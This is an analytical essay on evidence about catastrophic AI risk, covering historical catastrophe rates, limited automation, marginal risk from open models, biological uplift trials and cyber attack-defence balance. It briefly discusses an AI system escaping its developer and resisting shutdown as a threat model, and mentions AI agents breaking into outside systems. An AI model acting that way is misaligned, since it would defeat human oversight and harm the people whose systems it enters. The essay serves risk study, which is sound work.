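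Including other technologies gives a longer record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were epidemics, wars or famines, and no technology directly caused any of them. This is good evidence that new technologies do not usually lead to disasters on that scale. The paper still raises concerns about AI, which can copy itself and adapt as pathogens do, and which developers can train to coordinate as armies do. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether it is more like steam engines or pathogens, and the longer record cannot settle that.

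### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed if rare, extremely large events account for much of the total. Human height has no such extremes, so the average height of 100 adults will be close to the national average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights are heavy-tailed but still average about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured 100 of these people would probably miss the giants and put the average far too low.

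A short record can also understate the average financial damage. Suppose a technology does $100 million of damage in 99 years out of 100 and $1 trillion in the other. The true average is about $10 billion a year. But a four-year record has a 96% chance of containing only ordinary years, and its average would then be about 100 times too low.

Even with 2,000 years of records, the average death toll of a war is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from that period and estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the recorded one. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), raised this estimate to at least three times.

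Long quiet periods are common when large events are rare. *Forecasting* (2020) recounts that the Victorian historian Henry Buckle took nearly 40 years of peace as a sign that wars were becoming less frequent, and that the century that followed was the most murderous in history. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The peace would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. However, *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) cites other studies that place a change around 1950 or 1965. Clauset's result does not rule out such a change, but it suggests that any change was not dramatic.

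Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow this pattern, because there are too few recorded cases to show how large the worst losses could be.

### Disasters that precautions prevent

Successful precautions can also explain the absence of a catastrophe. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which sceptics take as a sign that experts had exaggerated the danger. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that programmers elsewhere had already fixed.

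A quiet New Year was likely whether the Y2K bug was minor or programmers had repaired a serious one, so it barely helps to decide between the two. The comparison with Italy is better evidence because Italy took fewer precautions. It would be better still if Italy had not benefited from the work done elsewhere.

According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, an internal NASA analysis had put the Apollo programme's chance of success below 5%, yet no astronaut died in space. Jones attributes this to the extraordinary care people took because they knew the danger. After the Moon landings, NASA instead concluded that such calculations were too pessimistic, and it largely avoided them when designing the shuttle. Apollo's success could not show that the care had been unnecessary, although the analysis may well have been too pessimistic.

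AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that this training has prevented one, which would be a reason to continue it, or that there was nothing to prevent, which would be a reason to stop. It would be more informative if users removed the safeguards from capable models and a long time passed without those models being involved in a catastrophe.

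### Extinction and observers

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, whether the yearly risk was 1% or 20%. Some philosophers conclude that this observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so survival is no evidence about the risk of extinction.

Others reject this view with an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which 50 expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival still seems strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. The dispute remains open, but it matters little for smaller catastrophes. An epidemic that killed a million people would leave billions to report it, so four years without an AI-assisted one are ordinary evidence about how likely such an epidemic is.

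### Which clean records would count

Each year without an AI catastrophe is some evidence against a high yearly risk. Anyone who would treat a catastrophe as evidence of a high yearly risk has to accept this, because both conclusions follow from the same probabilities. The objection that the qualifications above are excuses is therefore partly right. Someone who predicts a catastrophe can explain each year without one by saying that the systems were not yet capable enough, that the precautions worked or that the world was lucky. If no number of such years counts against the fear, evidence cannot weaken it, and a government could use it to justify any rule indefinitely.

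The past four years without a catastrophe are evidence against the view that the first chatbots would cause frequent catastrophes. Someone who has believed since 2022 that the risk was 20% a year should be less confident now, and someone who expected a catastrophe almost every year was wrong.

If the danger begins only at a higher level of ability, years without a catastrophe count as evidence only once AI systems reach that level. People who believe this should say beforehand which ability matters and how to test for it. For example, they might predict a 20% yearly chance of catastrophe once models can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ten years without a catastrophe after that point would favour a 1% yearly chance over a 20% one by about 8 to 1. If they then chose a more advanced ability, that would be a new hypothesis, and the old one would still have lost support.

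Lesser events can test some hypotheses much sooner. Feynman pointed out that if the shuttle's chance of failure was not very small, flights would show troubles and near failures. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and expects 100 serious near misses for each catastrophe should expect about one near miss a year. Four years without any would then have a probability of only 2%. In reality, AI agents have already broken into outside systems, but nobody knows how many such events to expect for each catastrophe.

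If a hypothesis says that AI will cause extinction without warning, but does not say when or at what level of ability, no record of past events could count against it. Years without a catastrophe cannot support it either, so its defenders need an argument from theory or experiment.

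## Limited automation of the economy as evidence about risk

People still do most of the world's paid work, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Some sceptics about catastrophic risk find this reassuring. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI system able to cause a catastrophe could also do a great deal of valuable work.
2. If AI systems could do a great deal of valuable work, the effects would soon show in the economy.
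3. The effects have not shown.

If all three are true, no current system could cause a catastrophe. But a system that cannot do something today may be able to do it next year, so sceptics are wrong to conclude, as they often do, that the danger must be distant. The argument is still better than counting years without a catastrophe in one respect, because job statistics come out every month and could weaken the sceptics' view long before any disaster.

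### Capability, adoption and automation

Capability is what a system can do, adoption is who uses it and how much, and automation is work that people no longer do. A chatbot that can prepare a tax return has that capability. An accountant who uses it to check a few sums has adopted it but still does the work. The firm has automated the work only when its staff no longer prepare returns.

Capability is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best score rose from 2.5% at the test's launch to 16.1% about eight months later. *The Labor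 Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved that score, about twice what Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored.

This score, called the "automation rate", measures what AI is capable of rather than how much work it has replaced, so it can rise even if no client stops using freelancers. Hinchcliffe warns against reading it as the share of jobs that AI will eliminate. In a freelance project, the worker receives a brief and delivers a file, whereas most jobs also involve working out what needs doing.

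AI systems do less well on work of that kind. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models a month later, including those two, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks models could complete had been doubling every four months, but that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

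AI adoption can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Software companies have gone much further in adopting AI. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed records from more than 700 of them, up to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, 95% of the companies had introduced AI coding agents and 80% used AI to help review code. Yet AI wrote only 23% of the review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing.

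### Studies of jobs and pay

The best early evidence for the third premise came from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, but had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. However, the surveys predate today's agents, and they covered only people with jobs, so they provide little evidence about people whom employers never hired.

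Young Americans may be in that position. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to study employment in jobs exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs did not see this decline. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze cannot explain the result, although a freeze on hiring junior programmers could.

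A June 2026 report by the World Economic Forum and the accounting firm PwC put the fall for this age group at 16%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs*. If that figure comes from the same payroll records, it adds little evidence beyond the first figure.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a study of graduates' records by economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau, sorts college majors into ten groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed majors included computer science, accounting and journalism. New graduates in the most exposed group were five percentage points less likely to find work at first than in the years before ChatGPT, and their initial earnings were 13% lower. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that about half of the loss in earnings came from a shift into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail.

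The timing casts doubt on the idea that AI caused all of this. The gap opened immediately after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could do little of a programmer's job and few employers had reorganised around it. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, which would have hurt computer science graduates even without chatbots. Employers may also have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve. In that case, AI reduced hiring before it could do the work, and the job losses would make it look more capable than it was at the time.

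The largest estimate of missing jobs has the same problem. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present. On that trend, the United States would have had about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it had. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

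A shortfall against a trend can have many causes, and its size depends on the base period. Comparing industries is more informative. In industries where AI use was widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed. Interest rates affect every industry, though not equally, so they explain this difference less easily than they explain the overall shortfall.

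The third premise is therefore weaker than it was. In April 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, in The Indian Express, could still describe the evidence of AI job losses outside the technology industry as anecdotal. But a sceptic can restate the premise as "the effects are still small", and the evidence supports that, because even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be less than 1% of all American jobs.

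### Measuring productivity

Small effects on jobs could mean that AI does not help much, or that it helps and employers keep their staff anyway. METR tested whether AI helps in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers in early 2025. Each developer listed tasks from a software project they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Davison recounts in *Does AI really make coding faster?* If workers' estimates are usually that far off, surveys that ask them how much time AI saves deserve little weight.

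METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on how long the tasks took.

METR (2026) considers the second trial unreliable because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on a third of a developer's tasks and does not affect the rest. The true saving is 20%, but a developer who submits only the unaffected tasks will show no saving. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than its estimate. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may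 have put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

Developers who write code faster do not necessarily produce more finished software. Chen and Stratton found that companies wrote 30% more lines of code after they introduced AI agents, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. Proposed code changes took 49% longer to get through review, and the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. Review had become the bottleneck, according to UA.News.

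A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much difference a bottleneck makes. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of the time on a project and AI does it ten times faster. The whole project then goes only 1.37 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the project would go only 1.43 times faster, because people would still have to do the other 70%.

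### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, apply this reasoning to whole economies. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and their spread through society, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades.

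Electricity is their main historical example. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little by putting electricity into existing factories. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they trained and supervised workers, which better motors could not have done for them.

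Narayanan and Kapoor give further reasons to expect delay. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it from documents. Where errors can cause serious harm, developers have to test slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly relying on a diagnosis that the doctor had already made.

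The two researchers have since conceded a good deal about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their tests. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. AI might find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how to speed up trials, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

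This view does not support the sceptics' second premise. If useful inventions take decades to change an economy, limited automation so far is weak evidence about what today's AI systems can do. In 1900, productivity statistics would have been a poor guide to what electric motors could do. A sceptic therefore cannot argue both that AI must be weak because it has changed the economy so little and that even powerful AI would change the economy slowly.

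Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly from deployment, so slow deployment would give people time to notice faults and correct them. This is plausible for job disruption and hospital accidents, but less so where a few users can do great harm or where a developer uses a system heavily before anyone else can.

### Harm that needs few users

Automating accountancy requires thousands of firms to change how they work, whereas a single group can misuse AI and has to succeed only once. That group does not need a regulator's approval, and it may tolerate frequent failures. No employer will rely on an AI agent that completes an office task correctly only 5% of the time. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of breaking into some network, has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^100).

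The attempts may not be independent, since one good defence could defeat all of them. Someone who fails to make a pathogen has also used up materials and risked arrest, so the calculation applies better to cyberattacks than to biological attacks. The calculation still shows how the same system could be useless to most businesses and dangerous when a few people misuse it.

AI systems' uneven abilities also weaken the first premise. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that excel at some tasks and fail at others that seem easier. When a software engineer told several chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, they advised him to walk. A system could be excellent at finding flaws in software and still make too many such errors to run an office.

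The premise is more convincing for loss of control. To escape its developer and resist every attempt to shut it down, an AI system would probably have to make long plans, recover from mistakes and deal with people, all of which employers also pay for. If Epoch's models cannot yet do a researcher's job to an employee's standard, they are less likely to be able to escape and avoid being shut down. Limited automation is therefore better evidence against an imminent AI takeover than against an AI-assisted cyberattack.

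### Use inside AI companies

AI developers can use their own systems long before customers do. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty.

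National statistics would not reveal this, because one company employs too few people to affect them and some of its best models are not on sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace of AI progress has hardly changed, but that this is hard to defend given the unreleased models. If the first dangerous system appears inside a developer, there might be no warning in the wider economy.

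The evidence for the acceleration has weaknesses. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The measure of progress relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these guesses very little weight. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and doubling the pace of research with an assistant is far short of AI doing the research alone. However, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

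Ordinary use can also be a poor guide to risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. Most of the economy therefore uses a version that Anthropic has restricted in the areas where misuse would be most dangerous.

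### Slow adoption followed by fast adoption

Even if AI adoption is slow now, it may speed up. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job only 36% of the time, so an employer has to check everything. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. These small improvements in each step can eventually make the system reliable enough that the employer can stop checking. The economy could look almost unchanged until many jobs reached that point at about the same time.

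Amdahl's law similarly implies that if AI does 90% of the work instantly, the 10% left to people limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. At 99%, the limit is a factor of 100. Each bottleneck matters less once AI can do that part of the work too. For example, an AI system that could review code reliably would remove the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found.

Electricity also fits this pattern, since productivity in American factories grew rapidly in the 1920s after decades of modest gains. AI could spread faster because most offices can use it without new buildings, and because new companies can organise themselves around it even if old ones are slow to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects more generally that superintelligent AI would be too different from earlier technologies for us to rely on their history.

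On the point about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people do not necessarily use software just because it is available to everyone. Workers still have to change their habits, and what one organisation learns about using AI may not transfer to another. New companies would also face the same licensing laws and cautious customers. More reliable AI would not remove those limits, though it might lead governments and customers to relax them.

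Both sides expect few effects in the early years, so the small effects so far barely favor either side. Freelance work should provide stronger evidence sooner than most jobs, because clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone or redesigning an office. If AI agents come to match professionals on nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and freelancers' earnings in those fields hold up for another five years, that would be strong evidence for slow adoption. If those earnings collapsed within a year or two, it would be much harder to argue that other kinds of work had decades to adjust.

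## Whether AI adds danger beyond existing tools

Terrorists could use textbooks and search engines before chatbots existed. The marginal risk of AI is the danger it adds beyond what such tools already allow, while the total risk also includes the danger that would exist without AI. If the yearly chance of a major biological attack were 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, the total risk would be 1.2% and the marginal risk would be 0.2 percentage points. A rule that stopped AI from helping any attacker would then prevent only one in six such attacks.

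The distinction between marginal and total risk matters most for misuse. For loss of control, the two are the same, because the risk would not exist without AI.

### The debate over open models

Marginal risk became a central idea in AI policy during a dispute over open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. Critics worried that open models would help people run scams or make bioweapons. Defenders replied that open models spread power and speed up research, and that much of the dangerous information was already online.

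*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that a policy brief urged people to judge open models by the risk they add to that of closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
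2. Establish how much danger exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show how much danger open models add, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could follow.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Leaving out a step can change the conclusion about whether AI adds danger. For example, a study showing that a model can write convincing scam emails may overstate the added danger if it ignores email filters, which may catch the scams whether a person or a machine wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

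They also applied the method to two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little danger when people used them to search software for flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they judged that open image models added considerable danger, because the models let people without technical skill make sexual images of real people, and new defences looked difficult. So the method does not always lead to the conclusion that AI adds little danger. However, it does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of.

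### Trials of AI help with biological weapons

Researchers have studied biological misuse the most carefully, partly because there is little direct evidence about it. They rely on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI.

The earliest results were mostly reassuring. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans.

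OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a test in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 was associated with a gain of 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. These gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. The difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, which needs no such correction.

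OpenAI itself pointed out this problem. Standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but when a company tests a model for danger, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that both studies had too many limitations for their findings to be conclusive.

In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose own study had tested the older GPT-4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift but had few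 participants.

All these participants only wrote answers or plans. The nonprofit Active Site ran the first large trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for stages of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

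Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though the gap could be due to chance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

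AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. AI models working alone often did better still. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently got much less out of the models than they could have, so uplift could rise as people learn to use AI, even if the models stay the same.

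A larger study of planning found no such effect in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts, who wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

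In the Amazon study, graders rated the model's biology instructions expert-level in 19% of cases, yet its users' plans were not materially better. This is a reason not to infer uplift from a model's knowledge. But the study's strict definition of "material" also makes real effects easier to miss, a problem OpenAI worried about in 2024.

### The dispute over laboratory skill

Some researchers took the Active Site result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the real obstacle. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and working out why. If novices mainly lack this skill, improving written advice will not help them much.

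Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) cast doubt on this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examines the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. It concentrates on a task in which people had to make some choices on a computer before they began the physical work. Only 29 people in the AI group began the physical work with choices that could have succeeded, although the original data had suggested that 56 had chosen correctly. Since only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, most had seemed to fail for lack of practical skill. The models had often given wrong advice, which models from 2026 no longer gave.

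Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, about twice what the original data implied. That figure may exaggerate how easy the physical work was, because people who recognised bad advice were probably more able than the rest. The finding still weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, since more than half of those who had seemed to fail at the physical work had little chance of succeeding at it.

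*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is much harder than following instructions. A laboratory trial with 2026 models would test both views. If Imperiale is right, better advice should make little difference to how many novices succeed.

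### Why the trials remain inconclusive

When few people succeed at a task, only a very large trial can show whether AI helps. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 10% with AI. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of people they need in each group is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

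where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 reflects the limit on false alarms and 0.84 reflects the chance of detection. With rates of 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 participants per group. That would probably have been enough to detect the difference it had planned for, with success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence either way. It is only about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the odds, even using the success rates that best fit each hypothesis.

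Even a larger trial would measure performance on a substitute for a real attack. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they could work for only four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help, while an attacker might have years and accomplices. Nobody knows whether these differences make AI look more or less useful than it would be in reality. When participants only write plans, as in the Amazon study, the experts grading the plans have to guess whether they would work.

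A trial's results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices could miss the people whom AI helps most.

Trials also measure only the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the risk depends on how many people try as well. If AI made the work look feasible to twice as many would-be attackers, the risk could double even if the success rate stayed the same. The risk could also fall if overconfident beginners followed bad advice and drew the attention of the police.

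Finally, Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. A null result for old models is reassuring about new ones only if the improvements since then do not matter for the task, and the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found suggest that these improvements do matter.

### Acting because tests cannot rule out uplift

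In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold of dangerous ability. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so after tests "could not rule out" that their models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

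This is a much weaker claim than saying that the companies had found uplift, as Active Site's pooled estimate illustrates. Its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, so the trial did not find that AI helps. But the range also includes 2, so the trial did not rule out that AI doubles the chance of success, though it does count against a tripling. A newspaper could accurately report either that researchers had found no significant uplift or that they could not rule out a large one.

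The choice between these standards also affects how companies test. A company that has to add safeguards only once it finds uplift can avoid the expense by running trials too small to find any. Requiring safeguards unless the company can rule uplift out gives it a reason to run better trials, because after a poor one it would still have to add them. But no trial can rule out every small effect, so a company that took this standard literally would have to restrict harmless models forever. Anthropic did not apply the standard that literally, as it had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards.

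The case for acting on such weak evidence also depends on the drawbacks of the action. Anthropic aimed its safeguards at a narrow range of requests and said they required only moderate extra computing power, though they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It could also remove them if later tests were reassuring. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was still largely justified. Those two judgements are consistent if the precaution has only minor drawbacks and is reversible (and if it works, which is a separate question). The same evidence would be a much weaker reason to ban a model outright.

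### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Real attacks provide much more direct evidence about cyber misuse, but here too it is hard to tell how much harm to attribute to AI, because a criminal who gets malicious code from a chatbot might otherwise have bought it or written it more slowly. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would need to know how many attacks would have failed or never started without AI, and the incomplete records of losses do not show this.

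It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because both can use the same tools. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them, but the defender can search the source code before anyone else has the software. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved.

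AI can leave people less safe even if it speeds up both attackers and defenders. In a hypothetical case, a defender finds a software flaw on day 10 and needs 30 days to get the repair onto customers' computers, so customers are safe from day 40. An attacker finds the same flaw on day 30 and has 10 days to exploit it. If AI makes both searches ten times faster but does not speed up the repair, the defender finds the flaw on day 1 and customers are safe from day 31, but the attacker finds it on day 3 and has 28 days to exploit it.

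If the defender instead uses AI to find and repair the flaw before releasing the software, the attacker has no time to exploit it. The balance therefore depends on how quickly people repair software as well as how well AI finds flaws. Large software companies may become safer while hospitals and small firms that update their systems slowly become more exposed. The balance also depends on who gets new models first. A developer that gives trusted organisations early access, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models, may give defenders a head start, but releasing an open model makes it available to both sides at once.

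Biological defences usually take longer to put in place. A company can send out a software repair within days, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach millions of people. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes earlier warning systems and better diagnostics. If such projects succeed, they will reduce the danger from natural epidemics too, but an attack could come before they are ready.

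### Whether regulators should wait for proof of marginal risk

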